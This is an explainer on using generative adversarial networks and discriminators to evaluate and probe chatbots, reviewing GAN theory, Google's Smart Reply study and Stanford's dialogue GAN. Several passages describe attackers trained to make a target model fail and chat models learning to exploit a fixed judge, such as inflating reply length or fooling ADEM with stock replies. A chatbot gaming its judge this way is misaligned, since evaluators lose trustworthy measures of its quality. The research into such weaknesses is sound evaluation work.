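# Using generative adversarial networks to find weaknesses in conversational AI

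## How a generative adversarial network can serve as a test of a chatbot

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of machine-learning models trained against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images or sentences. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated samples and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and tried it on images. They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

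After training, the generator is the useful part for making new images, but the discriminator is more useful for testing a chatbot. If it can separate a chatbot's replies from the replies that people wrote to the same messages, then the chatbot's replies differ from human ones, and the replies it rates least human show where. The chatbot under test is the target model. A judge is anything that scores the target model's replies, whether a model, a rule or a person, and a discriminator is a judge trained to tell machine-written text from human-written text. Researchers have also built attackers, which are generators that write either messages meant to make the target model fail or replies meant to get past a judge. An attacker or judge used to find failures is called a probe.

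### The game and the best possible discriminator

For a chatbot, each sample is a reply y to some message. The discriminator outputs D(y), its estimate of the probability that a person wrote y. (It receives the message as well; the notation leaves that out.) Both models train on a single quantity:

V(D, G) = E_human[log D(y)] + E_machine[log(1 − D(y))]

E is the average over human replies in the left-hand term and over the generator's replies in the right-hand term. V is high when D is near 1 on human replies and near 0 on machine replies. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. This is a minimax game, in which the generator minimises the maximum V that the discriminator can reach. Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once, then the generator once, and repeated. They noted that early in training the generator is so poor that the discriminator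 rejects its output with near certainty, which makes log(1 − D) almost flat and leaves little slope to learn from. They therefore trained the generator to maximise log D instead, which has the same end point and a much steeper slope at the start.

Now hold the generator still and let the discriminator assign any score it likes to each reply. Write p_human(y) and p_machine(y) for the probabilities that a person and the machine give reply y. That reply contributes

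p_human(y) log D(y) + p_machine(y) log(1 − D(y))

to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives p_human(y) / D(y) = p_machine(y) / (1 − D(y)), and therefore

D*(y) = p_human(y) / (p_human(y) + p_machine(y)).

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) derives the same expression from Bayes' rule. If a coin flip decides whether a reader gets a human or a machine reply, D*(y) is the probability that reply y came from a human. When the machine's distribution matches the human one exactly, D* is 1/2 everywhere and the generator can't improve its objective any further, so the objective doesn't reward writing better than people do.

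To turn scores into verdicts, label a reply human when p_human is the larger probability and machine otherwise. On balanced data, half human and half machine, this rule is right with probability ½ Σ max(p_human(y), p_machine(y)). The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them, and each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the expression simplifies to

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2, where TV = ½ Σ |p_human(y) − p_machine(y)|.

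TV is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no reply in common. Hashimoto and colleagues prove the equivalent result that twice the lowest possible error rate equals 1 − TV.

An invented example shows what the formulas pick out. Someone writes "I've moved our call to Monday, OK?" and only three replies ever occur.

| Reply | People | Machine | Gap | D* |
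|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| "Ya" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| "Monday works" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.625 |

The gaps add up to 0.8, so TV is 0.4 and the best accuracy is 70%. No discriminator that receives one reply at a time can do better on this message, regardless of its size or training time. "Thank you" scores 0.25, so it comes from the machine three times out of four. The score is low because the machine overuses the phrase, not because there is anything wrong with it, and people use it a fifth of the time. "Ya" scores highest because the machine produces it too rarely, although it is neither the most common human reply nor obviously the best one.

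In real conversation nobody knows p_human, so researchers train a network on samples and hope that it comes close to D*. Apart from sampling error, the network's accuracy on new replies cannot exceed that of D*. The test is therefore one-sided. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a judge with limited information may detect that a model is poor but cannot certify that it is good. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) notes that an accuracy of 50% can mean either that the replies are indistinguishable from human ones or that the discriminator performs poorly.

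Human judges can also miss flaws, because they know roughly what people say but don't know the distribution of the machine's outputs. Hashimoto and colleagues imagine a model that can return only one sentence, but a good one. A person who reads it once can do no better than chance at telling whether a human or the model wrote it, just as with a perfect model. A discriminator trained on many of the model's outputs can detect the repetition.

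### Getting a training signal through text

Image GANs depend on small changes. If a pixel has brightness 0.50 and a slightly brighter one would raise the discriminator's score, training follows the derivative of that score back through the image to the generator's parameters and adjusts them so that the next image has a pixel at 0.51. A language model instead picks tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed list. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains that a "slight change" then makes little sense because the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to it. For example, no token lies one per cent of the way from "Thank" to "Ya". Choosing a token breaks the chain of derivatives, so the generator gets no gradient.

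Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) lists three ways around the obstacle. A generator can output continuous values that a later step decodes into words. It can use a smooth approximation to the choice of token. Or it can learn by policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes sampled outputs more likely when they receive a high reward, which is the number that training is meant to increase.

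Yu and colleagues chose policy gradients, with the discriminator's score as the reward. The average reward is J = Σ p_machine(y) D(y). Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of J becomes

∇J = E_machine[D(y) ∇ log p_machine(y)].

The derivatives are only of the generator's probabilities, which change smoothly even though the tokens are discrete. D only supplies a score for each reply. The procedure is to sample some replies, score them, and shift probability towards the ones that scored well. Researchers often subtract a baseline, such as the average score, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. In the Monday example, the machine's average score is about 0.41. "Ya" scores 0.34 above that and "Monday works" 0.21 above, so both become more likely. "Thank you" scores 0.16 below the average and becomes less likely.

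A single score for a whole reply doesn't identify which word made it recognizable as machine-written. Yu and colleagues estimated the value of each token by completing the unfinished sentence several times and averaging the discriminator's scores for the completed versions. They first trained the generator to predict real text in the ordinary way, then trained the discriminator on the generator's output, and then alternated between training the two.

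Early text GANs were small, according to *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers have since used policy gradients to apply the method to much larger models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained chat models of up to 14 billion parameters against a discriminator that was trained alongside them, though their reference text came from another chatbot, GPT-5-Chat. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) instead used program fixes and stories written by people.

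GANs are still prone to mode collapse, their best-known fault, in which the generator settles on a few outputs that score well and stops producing others. In the Monday example, this can happen if the discriminator is frozen at the scores in the table while the generator keeps training. The generator then earns the highest available average reward, 0.75, by answering "Ya" every time. A retrained discriminator would detect this easily, since TV has risen from 0.4 to 0.7 and the best accuracy from 70% to 85%, and it would lower the score of "Ya" to about 0.23. But the generator may still not recover. In a toy experiment that Goodfellow's tutorial reproduces, the generator moves from one output type to the next as the discriminator learns to reject each, and never covers them all. Policy gradients make recovery harder, because a reply that the generator has stopped sampling earns no reward,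 so training has no obvious way to bring it back.

According to the tutorial, complete mode collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. One remedy it describes is to show the discriminator a whole batch of samples, so that it can treat unusual similarity between them as evidence that they were generated. If an attacker used to test a chatbot collapses, the tester could end up with a thousand reported failures that are all rewordings of one.

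### Which model writes, and which models learn

A probe can judge the target model's replies or also write the messages that prompt them. A reply-judging probe takes messages from an existing collection, collects the target model's answers and scores them. It can expose habits that are common in ordinary use, such as the overused "Thank you", but it misses any failure that no message in the collection triggers. In a message-writing probe, an attacker writes the user's message, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker's reward rises when the answer is bad. Human red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system fail, do the same job by hand. The attacker can learn without access to the target model's internals because a policy gradient requires only the final score.

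The accuracy formula applies only to judging replies. An attacker searches for messages that make the chatbot fail, and these may be nothing like the messages people send. A success rate of 40% therefore measures how often the attacker succeeded, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter the problem.

"Adversarial" also covers several training arrangements, which the literature does not always distinguish. In a strict GAN, both models train jointly. Li and colleagues did this for dialogue, with the chatbot as the generator. The chatbot then trains on the faults that the discriminator finds, so the final chatbot is no longer the one that had them. To test an existing product, a tester can freeze the target model and train only the discriminator. Kannan and Vinyals (2017) did this in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models* with Google's Smart Reply, a deployed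 feature that suggests replies to emails. They state that they did not train the two models jointly, but *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment as training a GAN, using the term loosely.

The other loose arrangement trains an attacker and keeps the judge fixed. If the judge wrongly marks some harmless answer as a failure, training pushes the attacker towards whatever message produces that answer, and the test records more and more failures that did not occur. Chi and colleagues measured how fast a learner can exploit a fixed judge, though the learner in their setting was the chatbot itself. With a frozen discriminator, the chatbot was producing excessively long replies, up to 1,300 tokens, after about 300 training steps. With a discriminator that kept learning, they saw no sign of this over thousands of steps. Joint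 training therefore seems to protect against this kind of exploitation, and systems that give it up need some other check on the judge.

### Unlike human text is not the same as bad text

The mathematics above concerns the distance between two distributions, not whether a reply is useful, true or safe. Kannan and Vinyals acknowledged this limitation when they cautioned that the rarer replies their discriminator favoured were not necessarily better.

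A chatbot's replies can sound more typical while becoming less varied. Hashimoto and colleagues tested a chit-chat model at an ordinary temperature and a lower one, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often. At the ordinary temperature, a classifier that used crowdworkers' ratings of how typical each reply sounded could tell model from human 72% of the time. At the lower temperature, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing, so the replies had improved by the human ratings. But when the classifier could also use the probability that the model assigned to each reply, lowering the temperature raised its accuracy from 72% to about 75%, because the replies had become less varied.

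Readers often prefer text they can tell is artificial. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, showed 100 annotators pairs of answers to the same question, one written by a language model and one taken from a question-and-answer site or forum. The annotators judged the model's answer less human in 93.3% of comparisons but chose it in 60.4% of preference judgements. (They made both judgements on one screen, so one may have influenced the other.) In *HumT DumT* (2025), the replies users preferred were about 4% less human-like in tone than the ones they rejected. A discriminator would give the chatbot a lower score for that difference.

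A discriminator can also miss whether an answer is correct. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs using only the discriminator's score as its reward, it learned to make small edits like those human programmers make, but its fixes were no more likely to work. Accuracy rose, from 50% to 65%, only when a fix had to pass its tests before the discriminator's score counted. The researchers also warn that a discriminator given raw text can rely on any statistical difference, including verbosity and formatting.

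The opposite error matters more for safety. People write cruel and biased things, and a discriminator can't detect a chatbot that copies them faithfully. If people and the chatbot produce an insult equally often, D* gives the insult a score of exactly 1/2. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), one annotator disliked both the human and the machine answers in 22% of cases, partly because some of the human answers, from the Chinese site Zhihu, were mean-spirited.

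A tester can choose a better reference than general human text. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the reference could be what experts would write, in which case a reply that differs from it is more likely to be a worse one. To test for harm in particular, it is more direct to use a judge that scores replies for harm than one that classifies them as human or machine.

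## Google's Smart Reply: a discriminator trained against a fixed model

Kannan and Vinyals presented their short study of a single model at a workshop of the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016 and posted it online in January 2017. According to Deriu and colleagues, it was the first study of adversarial evaluation for dialogue systems.

### Why Google wanted an automatic judge

Smart Reply suggested three short replies to an incoming message in Inbox, a Google email app, and users could send any of them with one tap. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) report in *Smart Reply* that it assisted with 10% of the app's mobile replies. Google encrypted the emails, and its engineers could inspect only aggregate statistics on anonymised sentences that many users had written. So they couldn't show emails and replies to human raters, and Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that this made it harder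 to check the model's quality.

The usual automatic metrics were poor measures of reply quality. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of real replies, not how well it writes its own. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts the words and phrases that a reply shares with the one a person wrote. That works for translation because good translations of a sentence resemble each other, but good replies to a message often don't. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a film. The human reply turned the idea down and asked for something more active. A model that accepted and named a film would get a BLEU score of 0, although its reply was reasonable.

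Liu and colleagues also compared such metrics with human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On Twitter conversations, the best metric reached 0.36. On technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric correlated significantly with the human ratings. Ratings from two groups of people correlated with each other at about 0.95.

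Google had one measure that didn't require anyone to read emails, which was how often users tapped a suggestion. When engineers switched off the component that keeps the three suggestions from all meaning the same thing, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms. But this kind of experiment needs a finished product and live users, while a discriminator can train on private emails before release without any person seeing them.

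### The experiment

The target model was a pair of recurrent neural networks, which process text one token at a time. The first read the incoming email and the second wrote the reply. Google had trained them to maximise the probability of the replies people had sent. Kannan and Vinyals introduce this generator as the deployed model, but later describe it as trained on the same data and in the same manner as the deployed model. They kept it fixed throughout.

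The discriminator was another recurrent network, which read both the email and the reply. The researchers trained it on pairs from a held-out part of the email collection. In half of the pairs, they replaced the human reply with one sampled from the generator.

The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. No discriminator's accuracy can exceed 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine replies, averaged over emails. TV must therefore be at least 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25, which means at least a quarter of the model's replies would have to change for their distribution to match the human one.

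This bound is subject to sampling error, and Kannan and Vinyals don't give the number of test pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy would run from about 59.5% to 65.5%, and the lower end would support a distance of only 0.19. With 100,000 pairs, the sampling error would be negligible. They also don't mention a separate test set for the discriminator. If they measured its accuracy on its training pairs, 62.5% is probably too high and the bound may not hold.

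Deriu and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of a weak generator, while Kannan and Vinyals present it as a success against a highly tuned one. The result isn't enough to decide between these interpretations. A quarter is a minimum that a better discriminator might have raised, and without a second model for comparison, it is hard to say whether 62.5% is high.

Kannan and Vinyals found it somewhat surprising that the discriminator did better than chance at all, since it was no more powerful than the generator. Sampling may be part of the explanation. Shao, Gouws and colleagues (2017) observed in *Generating High-Quality and Informative Conversation Responses with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that conversation models of this kind spread their probability too widely, so small errors accumulate as the model samples one token after another. The discriminator receives the whole reply, including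 these accumulated errors.

### Which replies scored highest

To see what the discriminator had learned, Kannan and Vinyals took 100 donated emails and sampled 100 replies to each. They ranked the replies twice, by the discriminator's score and by the probability the generator assigned them. The discriminator's scores rose strongly with length. Among replies of equal length, the average rank correlation between the two was −0.02.

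That figure is easy to over-read. It means that the rankings were unrelated, not that they were opposed, and even an ideal discriminator need not reproduce the generator's ranking. But a discriminator that assigned scores at random would also get a correlation near zero. The evidence that this one had learned something besides length comes mainly from examples:

| Email | Length | Top two by discriminator | Top two by generator |
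|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday?" | 1 | "Ya", "Maybe" | "Yes", "No" |
| "Actually, yes, let's move it to Monday." | 3 | "Oh alright.", "That's fine" | "Ok thank you", "That's fine" |

The discriminator consistently left "Thank you" out of its top replies and ranked "Ya" above "Yes". "Ya" may be the worse answer for Smart Reply, because Kannan and colleagues wanted to keep very informal replies, such as "yup, got it thx", out of its suggestions.

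### Whether the discriminator found the weaknesses

Kannan and Vinyals conclude that the discriminator detected two weaknesses of the model, the length distribution of its replies and its reliance on stock phrases. They acknowledge that people had already documented both. Vinyals and Le (2015), for example, had reported in *A Neural Conversational Model* that their chatbot gave "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers".

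Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016) had seen the same bias in a deployed chat-suggestion model, and *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning* explains how it arises. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. "How are you?" has many good answers, and they split the probability among them at each word where they differ. A long correct reply can therefore end up less probable than a short wrong one. Training doesn't reliably correct this, because it separates the two replies mainly at their first token.

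Blandness was also a known problem. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) showed a model whose top answer to "How old are you?" was "I don't know." They penalised replies that fit almost any message by subtracting a multiple of log p(reply), the reply's log probability regardless of the message, from each reply's score. Smart Reply already had a similar penalty, which pushed "Yes!" out of the ten highest-ranked replies to an email asking whether the user could join a meeting.

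Rediscovering known faults is a sensible first check of a new method, but it is a weak one here. The discriminator produces only scores, so a person has to look through the ranked replies and name the pattern, and these researchers already knew which patterns to look for. The study does not test whether they would have noticed a fault that nobody had described.

The match on length is also looser than it appears. Sountsov and Sarawagi observed the bias in replies that a search had picked as the most probable, whereas the discriminator received random samples. A model can give its highest probability to a short reply and still produce long replies about as often as people do when it is sampled. Comparing the lengths of the sampled and human replies would have shown whether the samples had the same bias, but Kannan and Vinyals report only how the discriminator's score varied with length. They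 also do not report how well a classifier could have done using word count alone.

They concede that the discriminator relied too heavily on length and favoured long replies even when these were incoherent. This would matter a great deal if a developer used the score to choose between models. Shao and colleagues found that forcing models of this type to write longer replies often made them less coherent, producing sentences such as "I don't own a gun, but I do own a gun." Human raters may have the opposite bias. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, noted that people tend to rate shorter replies higher, perhaps because a generic reply suits more conversations.

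Kannan and Vinyals say they lack evidence that a model which fools the discriminator would do better with human raters. To test this, they would have needed human ratings of several reply models.

### Sampled replies and searched replies

A chatbot can choose its words by sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. It can also use beam search, which looks for the most probable whole reply by extending a handful of partial replies at each step and keeping only the best ones. Kannan and Vinyals report that sampled replies are harder for discriminators to detect, yet people usually find that some search gives the best quality.

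The two observations are consistent. Suppose a model has learned the exact human probabilities for the three replies in the earlier example: 0.2 for "Thank you", 0.3 for "Ya" and 0.5 for "Monday works". If it samples from these probabilities, its replies match the human distribution and no discriminator can exceed 50% accuracy. If it searches for the most likely reply, it always answers "Monday works". The total variation distance is then 0.5 and the best discriminator reaches 75% accuracy, although the model is the same and "Monday works" is arguably the most helpful reply. A developer could therefore lower a discriminator's accuracy by switching from search to sampling, but users might like the replies less.

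Later work confirms that search leaves strong traces. Hashimoto and colleagues left beam search out of their experiments because its outputs had so little variety that a discriminator could tell them from human text almost perfectly. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues studied a milder restriction, top-k sampling, in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019). Top-k sampling draws each token from only the k most probable. They used GPT-2, an early large language model, and passages of 192 tokens. With k set to 40, a trained classifier identified 88% of passages correctly and human raters 64%. Without the restriction, the classifier fell to 79% and the humans rose to 71%. The restriction removed the odd word choices that people notice but left too many common words, which the classifier could detect.

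Whether people prefer text produced by beam search depends on what the model is writing. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) tested continuations of fiction, news and encyclopaedia articles. Beam search was the easiest method to detect and had the lowest average human rating, 2.00 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human text. The conflict that Kannan and Vinyals described therefore seems to apply more to short replies than to longer prose. Across 300 rated texts, the correlation between quality and a classifier's estimate of how likely the text was to be machine-written was only 0.097 and not statistically significant. The classifier used just two statistics, predictability and variety of wording, but the result doesn't support the idea that text is better when it is harder to detect.

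The discriminator judged raw samples from the model underlying Smart Reply. The product itself ran a beam search over a list of vetted replies, penalised generic ones and then made sure that the three suggestions differed in meaning. The discriminator's 62.5% accuracy therefore applies to text that users never received, and the study doesn't show how detectable the actual suggestions were.

### Three ways to evaluate a chatbot

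Kannan and Vinyals compare their method with two others. The first is to have people evaluate every new system in a consistent way, which would be ideal but too slow and expensive. The second is to collect human ratings of many replies once, train a judge (which they call a "critic") on them, and use it to score every later system. Their own method uses discriminators, which need no human ratings. Each research group could publish its own discriminator, and researchers would then test each new system against a variety of them.

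They expected two problems with a fixed critic. It might do badly on replies unlike those it was trained on, and researchers "may naturally find its weaknesses", so that systems would fit the critic instead of improving.

Lowe and colleagues built such a critic, called ADEM, from 4,104 rated replies to Twitter conversations. It agreed with human ratings much better than BLEU did. But *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that it was easy to fool. ADEM gave an average of 2.75 to human replies that crowdworkers had rated at least 4 out of 5, and the same average to those replies with their word order reversed. "fantastic! how are you?", given as the answer to every message, scored 3.18. Sai and colleagues were looking for faults deliberately, but a developer who kept whichever version of a chatbot scored best could exploit the same faults without noticing.

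A published discriminator would be as fixed as ADEM. Anyone who knew that the Smart Reply discriminator gave longer replies higher scores could raise a chatbot's score by lengthening its replies. Training a new discriminator for each system avoids this but makes accuracies hard to compare, because low accuracy may only mean that the discriminator was poorly trained.

It is also uncertain how well one group's discriminator would work on another group's chatbot. Ippolito and colleagues found that classifiers trained on text from one sampling method did poorly on text from another. Garcés Arias and colleagues got better results by training on text pooled from many generation settings. Their classifier trained only on GPT-2's output detected text from much newer open models almost as well as classifiers trained on those models. Sharing discriminators may therefore be workable if each one is trained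 on replies generated in many different ways, whereas Kannan and Vinyals trained theirs on random samples from one model.

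## Stanford's dialogue generator: testing whether the judge can be trusted

Kannan and Vinyals had no separate test of their discriminator's reliability. Li and colleagues proposed one in a paper for the EMNLP language-processing conference in September 2017. The paper has two largely independent parts. In the first, they trained a dialogue generator and a discriminator as a strict GAN. In the second, they trained new judges to evaluate the generator, and also tested the judges. These judges shared no parameters with the training discriminator, although the judge used for the main results had a similar design.

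Jiwei Li had previously trained a chatbot on hand-written rewards. According to *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Li's doctoral dissertation, these rewards favoured replies that were easy to answer, added something new and fitted the conversation. To measure ease of answering, the program calculated how likely a reply was to provoke one of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea". Li concedes in the dissertation that no hand-written reward can cover everything that makes a conversation good. A discriminator could instead learn the reward from human dialogue.

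### Training the two models together

The generator was a pair of recurrent networks, like the Smart Reply model, and it read the two previous utterances before writing a reply. Li and colleagues first trained it in the ordinary way, to predict the next line in OpenSubtitles, a large collection of film and television subtitles. They also trained the discriminator in advance on human and machine replies. Half of the machine replies came from random sampling and half from beam search, re-ranked to favour replies specific to the message. They then repeated this loop:

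1. Take a message and its human reply from the data, sample a reply from the generator, and update the discriminator to tell the two replies apart. Do this five times.
2. Take another message, sample one reply, score it with the discriminator, and update the generator by policy gradient with that score as the reward.
3. Update the generator on the human reply to the same message, as in ordinary training.

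Updating the discriminator five times for each generator update keeps its scores current. But if the discriminator becomes too much better than the generator, the generator can be left with nothing to learn from.

For a sampled reply y, the update in step 2 follows

(D(y) − b) Σ ∇ log p(y_t | message, earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over the tokens y_t of the reply. The baseline b comes from a third network, the critic, which reads the conversation so far and predicts what score the generator's reply will get.

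This formula gives every token in a reply the same credit or blame. Li and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that answers "What's your name?" with "I don't know". The human reply was "I am John". Suppose the discriminator gives the chatbot's answer 0.1 and the critic predicted 0.3. All three words receive −0.2, even though "I" was a good start and only "don't know" was wrong.

They tried two ways of scoring partial replies. The first, much like SeqGAN's method, averaged the scores of five sampled completions for each partial reply. Some completions of "I" will be sensible answers, so "I" gets a roughly neutral score. The method is slow because a reply of 20 tokens needs 100 sampled completions. A batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one graphics processor, so they split the work across eight.

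The second way was to train the discriminator on partial replies directly. Because the opening words of a reply appear again in every longer fragment, the discriminator overfits to them. Li and colleagues reduced this by using one random fragment from each reply, but the discriminator still became less accurate. They preferred the sampling method when time allowed. Tuan and Lee (2018), in *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation*, agree that sampling works better but takes more computation. They instead modified the discriminator to score every step itself, and they report that this beat earlier GAN methods on chit-chat with much less computation.

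### Why joint training broke down

Training failed without step 3 of the loop. When the generator learned only from the discriminator's scores, its perplexity on real replies rose sharply after a few hours, even though it had started from a working model.

According to Li and colleagues, the failure starts when the generator happens to get worse for a few batches and the discriminator becomes extremely good at recognising its replies. Every sample then gets a low score. The low scores mark the replies as bad but give the generator no example of a good one, and it has almost no chance of finding one by random sampling. The baseline can't help, because if every reply scores close to 0, the critic soon predicts 0, and D(y) − b is near zero for every reply.

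Their remedy was to train the generator on human replies, giving each a reward of 1. This is the same as ordinary training, so the final procedure alternates between training the generator to imitate people and training it to pass the discriminator. They also describe a variant in which the discriminator scores the human reply and the generator learns from it only if the score exceeds the baseline.

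Other researchers had similar trouble. According to *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), earlier text GANs depended on ordinary pre-training because of noisy gradient estimates, mode collapse and unstable training. It was also doubtful that the adversarial stage was worth the effort. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia and Larochelle (2018) measured both the quality and diversity of generated text, and found that ordinarily trained models beat the GANs they tested across the whole range of trade-offs between the two. On quality alone, lowering an ordinary model's temperature was enough to beat them. Li and colleagues don't report a measure of diversity, but in their published samples, the best trained system answers "I don't think so" to messages about a man's eyes being too big for his stomach, a pet snake flushed down a toilet, and DNA.

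Joint training now works on much larger models, with precautions. Chi and colleagues first trained the generator and discriminator for one pass through the reference replies. When they skipped this warm-up for the discriminator, the chat model's score from another language model fell from 50.8 to 49.0. The adversarial stage then had no advantage over plain imitation of the reference replies, which had scored 49.2.

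A discriminator can also forget how to detect a fault if it trains only on the generator's newest replies. A fault that disappears for a while drops out of the training data, and the generator can return to it later. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh replies then fell below chance once instead of six times, and the resulting chat models did 1 to 2 percentage points better in judged comparisons.

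When Damani and colleagues had their discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generator's stories swung up and down during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone made training steadier. The team says that engineering effort reduced the instability but did not remove it.

### Four tests with known answers

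To evaluate a finished system, Li and colleagues train a judge on human and machine dialogues and measure its accuracy on new ones. They define adversarial success as 1 minus that accuracy. If the judge is right 90% of the time, adversarial success is 0.1. The ideal score is 0.5, which means the judge does no better than chance.

A judge that guesses at random also produces 0.5, as does one that labels everything human, so a useless judge gives every chatbot a perfect score. Classifiers are usually chosen by comparing their accuracy on held-out data, but that isn't an independent check here because the chatbot's score is based on the same accuracy.

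Li and colleagues tested the judge on four problems with known answers. In two of them there is nothing to detect, so a perfect judge should score 50%. It should score 100% on the other two.

| The judge must separate | Correct adversarial success | Result from a coin flip | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues from other human dialogues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Machine dialogues from other machine dialogues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
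| Human dialogues from random utterances | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human replies from the line that came after them | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last and subtlest test replaces the real reply with the line that follows it. After "What's your name?", the real reply might be "I am John" and the next line "Nice to meet you, John". The second line is on topic and plainly human, but it is in the wrong place if it comes straight after the question.

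The evaluator reliability error is the average of the four errors, and lower is better. As the table shows, a coin flip gets 0.25. This is a useful reference point for the four judges that Li and colleagues tried, although they don't mention it. On fresh data, any judge should come close to 50% in the first two tests, since the two groups are the same. If so, nearly all of the error comes from the last two, and one can work out the average accuracy there:

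| Judge | Reliability error | Implied accuracy on the last two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.232 | 54% |
| Neural network, utterances joined end to end | 0.209 | 58% |
| Neural network, utterances encoded one by one | 0.193 | 61% |
| Word counts, neural features and reply probabilities | 0.152 | 70% |

The weakest judge was barely better than chance. Even the best was wrong about three times in ten when it had to tell a real reply from a misplaced one. The required answer of 0 is too strict, though, because a random line such as "I don't think so" will sometimes fit the message as well as the real reply, and no judge could be sure which was which.

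Li and colleagues used the third judge, with an error of 0.193, for their main results. They acknowledge that the fourth was more reliable but say they preferred the third because it was a single network trained from end to end. Choosing a judge for convenience is odd in a paper about judge reliability.

### Why random sampling scored best

None of the four tests compares machine replies with anything else, so Li and colleagues added another check, machine-versus-random accuracy. It measures how well a judge distinguishes the system's replies from human sentences chosen at random, without regard to the message. They treat high accuracy as good because low accuracy suggests that the system is passing as human by giving random replies.

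| System | Adversarial success | Machine-versus-random accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Ordinary model, most probable token each time | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Mutual information, re-ranked replies | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Mutual information, penalty on generic replies | 0.090 | 0.880 |
| Adversarial training, one reward per reply | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training, reward for each token | 0.098 | 0.952 |
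| Ordinary model, random sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |

The mutual-information systems use the method of Li, Galley and colleagues for avoiding replies that would suit almost any message.

Random sampling, which needed no adversarial training, scored nearly four times as high as the best adversarially trained system. Its score corresponds to a judge accuracy of 62.8%, almost the same as the 62.5% that Kannan and Vinyals found for sampled replies from the Smart Reply model. The judge was right 90.2% of the time against the best adversarially trained system. By the formula for the best possible accuracy, that system's replies were at a total variation distance of at least 0.8 from human ones.

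Li and colleagues found that the sampled replies were sometimes incoherent, irrelevant or ungrammatical. Asked "tell me how long have you had this falling sickness?", the sampling system produced "well everything you did was totally untrue." The best trained system answered "A few months, I guess." The sampling system responded to a line about doctors testing someone called Sammy with "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". They concluded that the high score did not make sampling the better system.

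The reliability errors suggest how this happened. The judge was good at detecting the narrow, repetitive wording that comes from searching for probable replies, but it often failed to detect when a reply didn't fit its message. Sampling replaced the repetitive wording with incoherence, so incoherent replies scored higher than bland ones.

The low machine-versus-random accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because real human replies would probably do badly on this check too. The third of the four tests measures how well the judge can tell human replies from random human utterances. The judge's errors on the third and fourth tests add up to about 0.77, again assuming it did well on the first two. If it did no worse than chance on either of these two, its accuracy on the third was at most about 73%. The sampling system's 67.9% is within the range that human replies could have scored,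 while a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to everything would approach 100%. A low figure is therefore a good reason to read the replies, but it doesn't prove they are incoherent.

The comparison also mixes two changes, one in training and one in how replies are generated. Li and colleagues mention beam search in describing how both the ordinary and the adversarially trained models produced replies, so the adversarially trained models' scores probably come from search. They report no results for random sampling from an adversarially trained generator, which would have shown whether the training brought the model's distribution closer to the human one, the goal of a GAN.

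More recent detectors can make the same mistake. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) tested Binoculars, a detector that needs no training examples and relies on human text being more surprising than machine text. At a temperature of 0.9, it ranked a machine text as more machine-like than a human one 94% of the time, where chance is 50%. At 1.1, where the model's output was turning into nonsense, this fell to 2%, so the detector almost always ranked the machine text as the more human of the two.

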